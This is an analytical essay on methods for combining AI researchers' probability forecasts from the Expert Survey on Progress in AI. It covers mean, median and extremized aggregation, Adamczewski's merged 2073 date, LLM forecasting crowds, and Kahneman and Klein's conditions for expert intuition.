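However, it doesn't work well when anyone answers 0% or 100%. A single answer of 0% makes the product zero and the combined forecast 0%, even if everyone else said 99%. A single answer of 100% makes the combined forecast 100%, and one of each leaves it undefined. Such answers are common in ESPAI. When respondents gave the probability of FAOL within ten years, the median answer was 0%. Many fitted curves are also so close to 0% or 100% in almost any given year that a computer rounds them to exactly those values, which is why Adamczewski could compare only the mean and the median on the full data.

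For HLMI, FAOL and the four individual occupations, he found that the median curve starts below the mean curve and later overtakes it. For early years, most people give a low probability, and a minority who give a high one pull up the mean. For much later years, most people are nearly certain, and a minority of doubters pull the mean down. The median is already below the mean in the raw answers. For HLMI within ten years, the mean was 18.3% and the median 10%. For FAOL within 50 years, they were 24.7% and 10%.

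The choice between mean and median also affects the survey's most quoted figures on risk. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the 2024 respondents gave a mean probability of 18.3% and a median of 10% that AI will cause human extinction or similarly lasting and severe disempowerment. A headline could accurately report either figure, though the mean is almost twice the median.

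### From 2047 to 2073

Adamczewski's preferred curve differs from the published ones in using the median, using his flexible fits, and pooling the answers about HLMI and FAOL. His table gives the years in which each curve reaches 20%, 50% and 80%.

| Curve | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean of gamma curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, mean of gamma curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL merged, median of flexible curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

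(The 50% date for FAOL is 2116 in the paper by Grace and colleagues. Adamczewski does not explain the difference.)

Nearly all of the move from 2047 to 2073 comes from merging the questions, rather than from replacing the mean with the median. Adamczewski notes that when he keeps HLMI and FAOL apart, his settings give 50% dates very similar to the published ones. In the table, the FAOL curve is at 20% in 2051 and the HLMI curve is only a little above 50%, so an equal average of the two would be just over a third. By 2110 that average would be 65%. Merging the questions would therefore move the 50% date well past 2047 even if the mean were still used throughout.

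Merging moves the middle of the forecast later, and taking the median makes the forecast narrower. The published HLMI curve takes 79 years to go from 20% to 80%, and the FAOL curve takes 792. The merged median curve takes only 55, although it includes the late and widely scattered FAOL answers. It passes 80% by 2103, while an equal average of the two published curves would still be at 65% in 2110.

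Adamczewski argues for merging because the two definitions describe nearly the same event, so a reader who wants one date should get one that uses all the answers. Publishing two dates lets people pick the one they like. He looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that reported either date. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one also gave the later FAOL date. He also points out that the survey team already pools people who named years with people who gave probabilities, even though these formats produce different answers, so strictly refusing to merge would mean splitting those too.

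On the other hand, the merged date depends on how the two questions are weighted, which the survey doesn't determine. Adamczewski resampled the FAOL answers to give both questions equal weight, but counting each answer once would have given HLMI more than twice the weight of FAOL and produced an earlier date. Merging also hides the gap between the two published dates, which is a useful warning of shared error. Adamczewski has only moderate confidence that merging is an improvement, and he wants the separate results to remain available. That seems right, since the merged date of 2073 is a compromise that doesn't resolve the inconsistency between the two sets of answers.

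### The disagreement behind one date

A single date doesn't show how far apart the respondents are, whichever rule is used to combine their answers. Adamczewski's most confident suggestion is to show the range of individual curves around the combined curve, which leaves the combined curve unchanged. In 2048, the combined curve is at 20%, but the middle half of the individual curves run from 1% to 60%. In 2103, the combined curve is at 80%, and the middle half run from 25% to 100%.

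Answers about HLMI alone also vary very widely. Asked how soon HLMI would have a 50% chance of arriving, 15% of respondents answered seven years or less and 15% answered 50 years or more. When they gave the probability of HLMI within 20 years, the middle 70% of answers ranged from 4% to 75%. When Adamczewski shaded the area containing 95% of the individual curves, it covered almost the whole chart. He worries that casual readers may mistake the far narrower confidence band on the published charts for the range of opinion.

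The individual curves for FAOL are unusually split for 2080 and 2100, with one large group near 0% and another near 100%. The published average for 2100, a little under 50%, comes largely from combining these two confident, opposing groups rather than from undecided respondents.

Some of this spread comes from the questions. The merged curve combines two milestones and two answer formats, and a respondent might have given a very different forecast if the software had assigned her another version. Adamczewski accepts that a purist could therefore call expert opinion undefined or unstable rather than divided. He still thinks a combined result is necessary, but he recommends reporting two points on the curve, such as 20% by 2048 and 80% by 2103, instead of a single 50% date.

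### What each rule assumes about extreme answers

The arithmetic mean of the respondents' curves is the forecast of someone who believes that one of the curves is correct but has no idea which. The diversity prediction theorem implies that, for any year, the mean's squared error can't exceed the average squared error of the respondents. The median's squared error can exceed that average. For example, if three people answer 0%, 100% and 100% and the milestone does not arrive, the median of 100% has a squared error of 1, while the respondents' average squared error is 0.67 and the mean's squared error is 0.44.

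The main weakness of the mean is that a mild opinion held by everyone can produce the same result as a strong opinion held by a few. The published 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 could have come from a field in which everyone put the chance at about 10%, or from one in which a tenth were certain and the rest ruled it out. Overconfident people strongly influence the early part of the curve.

The median limits the influence of extreme answers, because it doesn't matter how far above or below the middle an answer lies. But it can be erratic when a group is split. Suppose 51 people say 1% and 50 say 99%. The median is 1%, but if one person switches from 1% to 99%, it becomes 99%, while the mean rises by about one percentage point. The median also produces a more confident curve than the mean does, and it is hard to see why wide disagreement should justify more confidence.

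The geometric mean of odds, unlike the median, treats extreme answers as informative. Someone who says 0.1% instead of 1% is claiming to know a great deal more, and if she has good reasons, the combined forecast should reflect them. But if she typed a small number without much thought, the rule gives a careless answer a lot of weight. Extremizing goes further and pushes the combined probability towards 0% or 100%, to correct for each forecaster having information that the others lack.

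ESPAI's extreme answers may not be so carefully considered. More than a quarter of the respondents who gave probabilities for the automation of retail sales put it at 100% by 2073, which leaves no room for a war, a ban or a mistake about the technology. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *experts ai timelines are longer than you have been told* thinks people who answer 100% are overconfident, rather than using it to mean something like 90%. Grace suspects an error at the low end in the answers about extinction, where many entries of 0% or 1% might be better written as tiny fractions of a percent. This makes no difference to the median and almost none to the mean, she points out, but it could completely change the geometric mean of odds.

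A compromise is to winsorise the answers, which means replacing every probability beyond some limit with the limit itself, and then take the geometric mean of odds. Adamczewski tried this and found that the limit largely determined the result, so he does not recommend it for a headline figure. He did use it to describe the ordinary mean of the probabilities, which for both HLMI and FAOL gives roughly the same curve as the geometric mean of odds after raising probabilities below 10% to 10% and lowering those above 90% to 90%. He thinks this shows a lot of distrust of the respondents, given that the survey asked half of them for the years by which they thought the probability would reach 10% and 90%.

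AI Impacts announced the reanalysis in *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* and described the changes as improvements. Adamczewski is much more cautious about the median. He has "very low" confidence that it improves on the mean, calls the mean a reasonable option, and says he chose the median merely because it gives the same result in both directions. That property is convenient for the analyst but isn't evidence of accuracy. The arguments here favor the mean for ESPAI, because it can handle answers of 0%, 100% and millions of years, and has at least a weak guarantee about its error.

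Finding out which rule is most accurate requires comparing the rules' forecasts with what happens. The 39 narrower tasks will provide a test much sooner than HLMI. Adamczewski's code and the 2023 data are public, so anyone could calculate each rule's forecast for each task now and score the forecasts as the dates pass.

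## Correcting for shared information

If two forecasters both say 70%, their mean, their median and the geometric mean of their odds are all 70%. Whether 70% is the right combined forecast depends on why they agree. Suppose both started from 50% and then found evidence that the event would happen. If they found the same evidence, the second forecast adds nothing to the first, and 70% is correct. If they found different evidence, anyone who knew all of it should be more confident than either of them.

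The calculation is easiest in odds. Going from 50% to 70% means going from odds of 1 to odds of 7/3, so each forecaster's evidence multiplies the odds by 7/3. If the two pieces of evidence are independent (once the outcome is fixed, neither is any guide to the other), both multiplications apply:

1 × 7/3 × 7/3 = 49/9

Odds of 49 to 9 are a probability of about 84%. Ten forecasters who all said 70% on independent evidence would justify 99.98%.

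The forecasters might also both have relied on the same faulty study, in which case they have learned nothing and the right answer is still 50%. Shared information is sound evidence that forecasters have in common, while shared bias is a mistake they have in common. The correct answer could therefore be 84%, 70% or 50%, even though the forecasts are identical in all three cases.

*The Surprising Benefits of Base Rate Neglect in Robust Aggregation* (Kong, Wang and Wang, 2024) gives an extreme example, equivalent to two experts each seeing one of two fair coin tosses and forecasting whether the results differ. Each can only forecast 50%, although together they know the answer. No rule that uses only the two forecasts can recover it.

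### A starting point that everyone shares

Forecasters usually share some background knowledge, such as how common an event is, and averaging gives it too much weight compared with what each person has learned separately. In another example from Kong and colleagues, a disease affects 15% of people and a doctor's test for it is 80% accurate. After a positive result, the patient has a 41% chance of having the disease. Suppose a second doctor runs an independent test of the same accuracy, also gets a positive result, and so also forecasts 41%. The odds start at 15 to 85 and each positive test multiplies them by 4, so the correct combined probability is 74%, but the average of the two forecasts is 41%. In log odds (the logarithm of the odds), the average gives the 15% its full weight and each test only half.

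Kong and colleagues found that the forecasts of two experts who partly ignore the starting point can be easier to combine than those of two perfect reasoners. If each doctor gave the 15% only half its proper weight, adding their log odds would count it exactly once. In the team's experiment, some participants ignored the starting point, some used it correctly, and some gave answers that barely moved from it. Across the whole sample, a simple average beat the rules the team had designed to correct for this.

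### Extremizing

To extremize an aggregate forecast is to move it away from 50%, towards 0% or 100%. The usual formula multiplies the log odds by a number a:

log[p′/(1 − p′)] = a × log[p/(1 − p)]

Here p is the aggregate before the correction and p′ is the aggregate after. In the example with two forecasters at 70%, a should be 2 if their evidence is independent and 1 if it is the same. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* develops this into a general model in which the best amount of extremizing depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps.

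*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) explains why a plain average tends to be too close to 50%. First, probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%. If the best possible forecast is 90%, a forecaster can be too high by at most 10 points but too low by as much as 90, so random errors pull down the mean but not the median. Second, sensible forecasters stay closer to 50% because they know they lack some of the evidence. Each may be perfectly calibrated, but the group has more evidence than any of its members and should be more confident. This affects the median as well as the mean.

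Baron and colleagues tested the idea in a tournament in which 1,973 people forecast international events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. For each question, they split the forecasters in half by self-rated expertise. They looked for the value of *a* that gave the lowest Brier score, an average squared error, across 80 questions.

| Forecasts combined | Best a | Brier score before | Brier score after |
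|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, mean | 2.43 | 0.187 | 0.148 |
| Experts, median | 1.78 | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| Non-experts, mean | 3.08 | 0.196 | 0.139 |
| Non-experts, median | 2.34 | 0.184 | 0.153 |

The experts needed less extremizing, which fits the theory, since they presumably thought they were missing less information. After the correction, the non-experts' mean was the most accurate forecast in the table. These gains are somewhat overstated because the team chose the value of a and measured the improvement on the same questions.

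Other analyses of geopolitical forecasts support the same conclusion. Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, used forecasts of 69 events by more than 1,300 experts. Their rule for combining forecasts, which has one adjustable number, did better than several common rules. Turner et al. (2014), in *Forecast Aggregation via Recalibration*, got their best results from a simple model that adjusted each person's forecasts and then averaged the log odds, which improved the Brier score by 26.7% compared with plain averaging.

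Extremizing increases the error when the crowd is on the wrong side of 50%. If an average of 70% becomes 84% and the event happens, the squared error falls from 0.09 to 0.02. If the event does not happen, it rises from 0.49 to 0.71. The correction reduces the average squared error only if events the crowd puts at 70% happen more than about 77% of the time. Baron and colleagues found that some questions had such surprising outcomes that the best a for those questions alone would have been negative, which means reversing the crowd's opinion. They also found cases where the best a was below 1, presumably because the forecasts were already too extreme.

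Nobody knows what value *a* should take for HLMI. The forum post *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* cites the freedom to choose it as a reason for scepticism. Analysts can estimate *a* from similar questions that have resolved, but the arrival of HLMI has no close precedent. They would also need to know how much the respondents' evidence overlaps, and ESPAI's HLMI question collects forecasts without the evidence behind them. AI researchers read many of the same papers and see the same product launches, so the tournament values of *a* are probably too high for them.

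The starting point matters even more. *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean*, a paper on combining forecasts, notes that, strictly speaking, the correction should move the forecast away from the prior probability (the one people would give before seeing their own evidence), which need not be 50%. For the two doctors, the usual formula with a = 2 moves the forecast away from 50%, turning 41% into 33%, while moving it away from the prior of 15% gives the correct 74%.

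ESPAI's published curve gives HLMI a 10% chance by 2027. With the experts' value of 2.43, the usual version of extremizing, which pushes probabilities away from 50%, reduces this to 0.5%. If the respondents started from a prior of 5%, extremizing away from that prior raises the 10% to 24%. ESPAI's HLMI question does not ask for a prior, so the survey gives no basis for choosing between these results. The usual version would also leave the 50% date at 2047, because it does not change a probability of exactly 50%.

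### How much each method gains from bias, information and noise

The Bias-Information-Noise model separates the reasons why one set of forecasts is more accurate than another. It treats an event as the result of many signals, some favourable and some unfavourable. Their total is Z*, and the event happens if Z* is above zero. Forecaster k notices only some of these signals, and mistakes some irrelevant ones for evidence. The total she perceives is Zₖ. The model then defines

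bias = E[Zₖ] − E[Z*]

information = Cov(Zₖ, Z*)

noise = Var(Zₖ) − Cov(Zₖ, Z*)

Bias is the difference between the average total of what a forecaster perceives and the average total of what decides the event. Information is how closely the two move together, measured by their covariance. Noise is the rest of the variation in what she perceives.

Satopää and colleagues fitted the model to the tournament forecasts described earlier, after the outcomes were known. They compared individual forecasters with several aggregators and estimated how much of the improvement came from changes in bias, information and noise. For people without training in probability, forecasting 30 days ahead, the plain average improved the Brier score by 0.07 by reducing noise, but worsened it by 0.02 through greater bias and lower information, for a net gain of about 0.05. The table shows the sources of improvement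 for untrained forecasters.

| Aggregator | Noise | Bias | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of probabilities | Almost all of the gain | Some loss, mainly at long range | Some loss, mainly at short range |
| Probit average | Almost all of the gain | Little change | Little change |
| Regularized Bayesian aggregator | About half of the gain | Gain, mainly at long range | Gain, mainly at short range |
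| Prediction market | Part of the gain | Larger gain than the Bayesian aggregator | Larger gain than the Bayesian aggregator |

A probit average converts probabilities to positions on a bell curve, averages the positions and converts the result back to a probability, which avoids the pull towards 50%. The regularized Bayesian aggregator estimates how much of the disagreement between forecasters must be noise and treats some of the rest as separate information. It then usually moves the probit average further from a prior. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if the event happens, and the price serves as the forecast. The markets gave the largest overall improvement in the table, but the evidence comes from only two markets in one year of the tournament.

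The more ambitious methods helped much less with superforecasters, the top 2% of performers in an earlier year. Averaging their forecasts worked about as well as any other method. Satopää and colleagues think these forecasters had already found most of the useful public information, so their remaining disagreement was mainly noise.

The Bayesian aggregator also did worse than the probit average when nearly all the forecasters were on the same team. Team members had already exchanged information, but the aggregator still treated some of their disagreement as a sign that they had separate evidence. The same problem could easily arise with AI researchers who follow the same literature.

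"Long range" in this study means about 60 days. Satopää and colleagues suspect that people are roughly equally ignorant about the distant future, so there is little separate information to combine. For long-range questions, they suggest giving forecasters relevant base rates (how often similar events happen) to reduce bias, then averaging the probits to reduce noise. This is sensible for HLMI, but researchers would first have to agree on which past events are similar. Fitting the full model would require outcomes for many comparable forecasts, which no survey can yet have for HLMI. A prediction market doesn't need past outcomes, but its traders might have to wait decades to be paid.

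### Asking people to predict one another's answers

Another way to find out what information people share is to ask them to predict each other's answers. In 2017, Prelec and colleagues proposed such a method, called the surprisingly popular answer. Suppose researchers ask 100 people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and 65 wrongly say yes. Everyone also predicts how many will say yes. Those who said yes expect 90% to agree. The other 35 know that the capital is Harrisburg, but they also know that many people think it is Philadelphia, so they expect 70% to say yes.

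The average prediction is 0.65 × 90% + 0.35 × 70% = 83%. Only 65% said yes, so "yes" was less popular than people expected. "No" received 35% of the votes instead of the predicted 17%, which makes it the surprisingly popular answer. It is also the correct one. The method works here because people who know the right answer also know about the common mistake, while those who make the mistake are unaware of it.

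Palley and Satopää use a similar idea for numerical estimates. Each person gives her own estimate and predicts the average of everyone else's. Someone who relies only on common knowledge will expect others to answer much as she did. A gap between her estimate and her prediction suggests she has evidence she thinks others lack. The method uses the predictions to choose a weight for each person's estimate, so that common knowledge isn't overcounted in the average. Kong and colleagues mention such predictions and historical data as ways to correct for an overcounted starting point.

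Trying this on HLMI would take one extra question, such as "What average probability will other respondents give for 2040?" ESPAI respondents give only their own HLMI forecasts, and all the HLMI dates in the surveys compared earlier come from such forecasts. The extra question would be easy to add, and even if the answers didn't improve the estimated date, they would show how well researchers know one another's opinions.

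There is less reason to expect the surprisingly popular method to make forecasts of HLMI more accurate. In the Pennsylvania example, some people know the answer and understand why others get it wrong, whereas nobody knows when HLMI will arrive. Researchers who expect it very soon might believe they are a tiny minority when they are a large one. Their answer would then be surprisingly popular only because they had misjudged their colleagues. The method also doesn't correct a mistake that everyone makes. If all respondents trust the same faulty study and expect others to trust it too, their predictions of each other's answers will be accurate and the error will remain.

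### Giving more weight to better forecasters

Performance weighting gives people with a good record more influence on the combined forecast. To set the weights, organisers normally score each person on seed questions, which come from the same field as the main question and have answers that are already known or soon will be. *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* (Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2021) reports that weighted combinations have done better than equal weighting in earlier tests, but those tests used estimates of quantities, not probabilities of events. Scoring people reliably on event probabilities takes many more seed questions, because the scores are less stable.

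In the geopolitical tournaments, organisers had hundreds of questions. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues list identifying talented forecasters among the five reasons for their team's success, together with training, teamwork, elite teams and better algorithms. Satopää and colleagues tested a rule that gave more weight to people who had been accurate in the past and who updated their forecasts often. It reduced bias and combined some separate information, but adjusting the group's average according to its past errors generally did as well without weighting forecasters differently. They tested each rule on questions they had not used to fit it, which makes the comparison fairer.

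When seed questions are impractical, Hanea and colleagues suggest weighting people by other signs of good judgment, such as the quality of their reasoning, how much they already know, or whether they change their minds after discussion. Most of their methods beat the simple average and the median, but the differences between methods were usually small.

ESPAI already contains possible seed questions in its 39 narrower tasks. In 2023, each task received around 250 estimates from a pool of 2,778 respondents, so the average respondent answered only three or four, far too few to identify the best individual forecasters. That might be enough to compare large groups, such as respondents who studied in Asia and those who studied in North America, whose HLMI forecasts differ significantly. If one group turned out to be much better at forecasting the tasks, analysts could give its HLMI answers more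 weight. They would still be assuming that skill at forecasting narrow tasks, such as folding laundry, carries over to forecasting HLMI, and researchers get little feedback on questions like HLMI.

### Discussion with a private vote

If forecasters have different evidence, they can share it. In the example at the start, two people with independent evidence would each move from 70% to 84% after exchanging it, and their plain average would then be right. If they discovered that they had read the same study, they would both stay at 70%.

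The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a structured way to do this. Participants first research the question alone and give an anonymous probability, with upper and lower bounds and their reasons. They then see a plot of the group's estimates and everyone's reasons, and discuss the differences. The organisers encourage them to consider why the opposite of what they expect might happen. Each person then gives a second anonymous estimate, and the organisers combine these mathematically. Hanea and colleagues used data from groups that followed this procedure, including some that estimated whether published social science findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the studies.

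Anonymity reduces the pressure to conform, but participants still see one another's numbers. Lorenz and colleagues showed in an experiment that this can quickly reduce disagreement without making the average more accurate. Exchanging reasons should help most when people know different things. It could also expose a shared mistake if someone in the group recognises it.

Applying the protocol to HLMI forecasts would require small groups, background research and a second estimate. ESPAI collects only one set of answers from each person, in about 16 minutes. Running the protocol with thousands of researchers would be expensive, but a few randomly chosen groups would be enough to find out how much discussion changes the answers. Participants' written reasons may be the most useful result, since they would show whether people had reached the same date from the same few arguments.

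### Crowds of language models

Researchers can study what happens when forecasters learn from similar sources by putting the same questions to many language models and scoring the answers. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, asked 15 models about 254 events from Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money. On the 94 questions that resolved after all the models' training data ended, the mean of their forecasts had a Brier score of 0.313, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time. The median did worse, at 0.343, and the geometric mean of odds did worse still. One would expect this if rules that give more confident forecasts are applied to a crowd that is often wrong.

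Douven then used older questions to learn a weight for each model. The best weighted combination scored 0.241, only slightly better than always saying 50%. It beat the plain average on just 46 of the 94 questions, and its overall advantage over the plain average came from large gains on a few of them. The weights tended to favour models whose errors differed from the others', and had almost no relation to how accurate each model was alone. Nine of the 15 weights were negative, so a higher probability from one of those models lowered the combined forecast.

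Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, reached a similar conclusion with models that could draw on retrieved evidence. The team, from the forecasting company Mantic, searched for the group of five forecasts that scored best on 113 questions, and the best group combined four models. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate alone, but excluding it lowered the group's score the most, by about 1.7 points on a scale where a forecast of 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Excluding either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, because their forecasts were so similar that one could largely replace the other. The team chose and scored the groups on the same questions and calculated no confidence intervals, so the exact numbers may not hold elsewhere.

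Discussion between models has produced small gains at best. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, Schneider and Schramm (2025) gave each model in a group of three the other two models' forecasts and reasons on 202 questions. Discussion reduced error by about 4% when the models were different and had the same background information. Groups of three copies of one model did not improve. This fits the idea that copies repeat one another's mistakes, but the 4% gain was the only significant result in four comparisons and would not remain significant after a standard correction for multiple tests. Giving the models extra information didn't make them more accurate, so the experiment could not show whether discussion helps by pooling evidence.

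These results make shared sources a plausible cause of shared error. Consistent with this, Spiro found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models from different companies. All three also gave "yes" too high a probability on average. Before ChatGPT was launched, human forecasters on Metaculus had a similar pattern of errors across five subject areas. This suggests to Spiro that the models learned existing human biases from their training data, but five subject areas are too few to establish that. The resemblance disappeared after the launch, whereas one would expect it to grow if people had started copying the models.

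Evidence on people who forecast with a model's help is weaker. Spiro's comparison of Metaculus forecasts before and after ChatGPT's release found that their spread did not narrow detectably, but it does not identify who used a model and could easily have missed a small effect. Metaculus users are also unusually good forecasters, with about half the squared error of the best model in the study, so they had little reason to defer to one. AI researchers answering a 16-minute questionnaire might behave differently.

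The 2016 and 2022 rounds of ESPAI closed before ChatGPT existed, but respondents in 2023 and 2024 could have consulted a chatbot. The published HLMI dates for the later two rounds combine all the answers, whether or not respondents used one. The organisers could ask respondents whether they did and compare the two groups, or they could measure a model's influence directly by asking a random half of respondents to consult it first. Either would be more informative than inviting several thousand more people, if many of them are likely to ask the same few models.

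## Expertise without feedback

Every rule for combining forecasts depends on the forecasters knowing something about the question. ESPAI's respondents know how to build AI systems, but that doesn't mean they can predict when HLMI will arrive. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI, a loose term for AI about as capable as people at most mental work). It points out that a researcher can publish as a specialist in one type of algorithm without being good at judging trends across the field or giving well-calibrated probabilities.

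A sceptic can develop this into an argument against relying on the published dates:

1. People develop reliable intuition about a subject only if it is regular enough to learn and they find out quickly whether they were right.
2. Forecasting the arrival of human-level AI meets neither condition.
3. Individual researchers' dates for it therefore reflect little skill.
4. Averaging forecasts cannot supply knowledge that none of the forecasters has.

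If all four claims are true, the 2047 date is good evidence of what researchers believe but nearly useless as a forecast.

### When experts can trust their intuition

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career running experiments that showed errors in people's intuitive judgments. Gary Klein studied fire commanders who made good decisions under time pressure. They compared their evidence in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) and mostly agreed, though they had expected to disagree.

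Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein describe skilled intuition as a form of recognition. An experienced fire commander senses that a building is about to collapse because something about it resembles earlier fires, even if he can't say what. Such intuition requires reliable warning signs, and enough practice with quick, clear feedback to learn them. Stock traders lack reliable signs, because any public information that could predict a share's price would already have changed the price.

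Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who often thought he could sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands, so his predictions came true because he infected the patients.

In *Competence in experts*, Shanteau (1992) had already argued that researchers studying expertise paid too little attention to the tasks that experts perform. According to Kahneman and Klein, his review found real expertise among livestock judges, astronomers and test pilots, and poor performance among stockbrokers, clinical psychologists and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors were on both lists. An auditor may be good at checking accounts receivable, for example, but much worse at spotting signs of fraud.

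Kahneman and Klein think most professions have "fractionated expertise", meaning that their members are skilled at some of their tasks but not others. This encourages overconfidence, because people who are right about familiar problems tend to trust themselves on unfamiliar ones. An expert's confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether she is right.

The first claim in the sceptic's argument is well supported, at least for intuitive judgments. It also explains how someone could be excellent at AI research but poor at forecasting AI progress. A researcher who changes a model's training method can often find out within days whether the change helped. But if she gives HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2047, she may wait decades to learn the outcome, and that single outcome will be weak evidence of her forecasting skill.

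### How much feedback AI forecasters get

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) compared the task of predicting when human-level AI will arrive with a list of conditions that help or harm expert performance, based largely on the work of Shanteau and of Kahneman and Klein. The only condition that clearly favoured the forecasters was that people expect them to make some errors. Most forecasters will never get any feedback on their predictions, and the kind of machine they are predicting has never existed.

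Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish progress that needs only a lot of work from progress that needs a new idea. People are fairly good at predicting the first kind. Video game companies often miss their release dates, but rarely by a very large margin. Mathematicians, by contrast, seldom try to predict when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859. If HLMI needs new ideas, its date is even harder to predict than a proof's, because nobody knows what those ideas are.

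However, some AI forecasting does offer feedback, because many other questions about AI resolve within months. A researcher can predict the best score on a coding benchmark six months from now, check the result and try again. In a few years she could build a long record of scored forecasts.

A researcher who keeps a record of her benchmark forecasts may learn to predict next year's scores accurately but still misjudge how much will remain to be done once AI has passed the benchmarks. Kahneman and Klein note a similar limit in financial analysts, who may be skilled at judging whether a company will succeed commercially but unable to tell whether its shares are underpriced. Few survey respondents are likely to have kept a record of their forecasts anyway. Researchers do seem to lack feedback on their forecasts of HLMI dates, but this would matter less if they practised on short-range questions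 and the skill carried over.

### What 95 predictions showed

Armstrong and Sotala also examined the dates people had given, using a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, an AI research nonprofit, had collected the predictions from the literature. Of these, 95 included a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, taking the midpoint of a range or the year to which someone gave a 50% chance. If a person had dated only a weaker or stronger form of AI, he used that date unadjusted.

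The predictions commonly differed from one another by fifty years. Armstrong and Sotala classed 62 as expert and 33 as non-expert, and found little difference between the two groups. In both, the most common prediction was 16 to 25 years ahead, accounting for 34% of expert predictions and 39% of non-expert ones. The 15 predictions that had already proved wrong showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that there was no sign that experts added anything of value.

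Predictions of when AI will arrive do not support the theory that people expect it near the end of their own lives, in time to save them from death. Of the 55 predictions that could be checked, only 12 gave a date within five years of the end of the predictor's life expectancy.

The comparison between experts and non-experts was mistaken. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced the mistake to a misread spreadsheet, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. According to the blog version, AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, the public data had no column for whether someone was an expert. The column for how each person had reached the prediction had 62 entries marked "expert authority", the same number as the supposed experts.

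This label seems to have covered experts who gave no reasons and non-experts who relied on expert opinion. An AI researcher who supported her predicted date with a model therefore counted as a non-expert. Five people, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, appeared in both groups.

Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by type of person. The table gives the share of each group's predictions that fell in two ranges.

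| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

Researchers and futurists now appear to have expected AI sooner than other people did, although Armstrong warned that the data were extremely sparse. This difference removes the original evidence that experts knew no more than anyone else, but it doesn't show that their dates were more accurate. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) suggests that people who are optimistic about AI are more likely to become experts in it, which could also explain the difference.

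The predictions still disagree widely, so many of the dates must be wrong by decades. The resemblance between failed and more recent predictions is weaker evidence. There were only 15 failures, and a prediction made in 1990 could have failed by 2012 only if its date was less than 22 years ahead. That limit alone would make short intervals more common among the failures.

### Forecasts based on trends

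Even if researchers have no reliable intuition about HLMI, they might be using other methods to forecast it. Some people forecast AI by extending a measured trend, such as the growth of computing power, and this calculation doesn't depend on having seen similar cases.

Good evidence supports preferring explicit rules to expert judgment when outcomes are hard to predict. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, that compared clinicians' judgments with predictions made by formula. The formulas were more accurate in 63 studies and the clinicians in only 8, with no difference in the other 65. Formulas can detect weak patterns that people miss, and they apply those patterns consistently. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) likewise concludes from case studies that models are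 superior to expert judgment.

The sceptic answers that these formulas were based on past cases. According to Kahneman and Klein, a good formula needs a body of similar cases, a measurable outcome, reasonable confidence about which variables matter, and conditions unlikely to change so much that the formula becomes obsolete. Someone forecasting HLMI can measure computing power precisely, but has no earlier arrivals of HLMI from which to learn how much is needed.

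Armstrong and Sotala found many predictions that AI would arrive once computers reached a certain level of power, often one based on the human brain. Forecasters have to judge what level is required, and nobody has been able to test those judgments. The choice strongly affects the predicted date. If computing power doubles every two years, raising the required level a thousandfold makes the date about 20 years later. The method also assumes that no new ideas are needed, and Armstrong and Sotala say its users often fail to justify this assumption.

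A trend forecast is still better than an unexplained date, because other people can check its assumptions and notice when the trend breaks. But ESPAI's headline dates combine both kinds. Respondents took a median of 16 minutes to complete the whole survey, which was enough time to recall an earlier calculation but hardly enough to do a new one.

### Pooling partial knowledge

A group can know more than any of its members. Suppose HLMI requires three steps, one after another, and everyone starts by assuming that each step will take ten years, or 30 years in total. Three specialists each know how long a different step will really take, which is 4 years for the first, 6 for the second and 11 for the third. Each specialist still assumes ten years for each of the other two steps, so their forecasts are 24, 26 and 31 years.

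The specialists' average is 27 years, and the correct answer is 21. None of them knew the answer, but their average is closer to it than the 30 years all three would have given without their special knowledge. Averaging removes only a third of the error because it gives each person's information a third of the weight. Someone who knew that all three had started from 30 could add their corrections (−6, −4 and +1) to it and get 21.

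The sceptic can accept this example but deny that it resembles HLMI. The example works because each specialist knows about one step. If their figures for their own steps are guesses, averaging will mostly bring the forecast back to the shared starting point. The specialists may also have all overlooked a step. If HLMI needs a fourth step that takes another 15 years, the correct answer is 36 years. All three forecasts are then too short, and no way of combining them will reveal the missing step.

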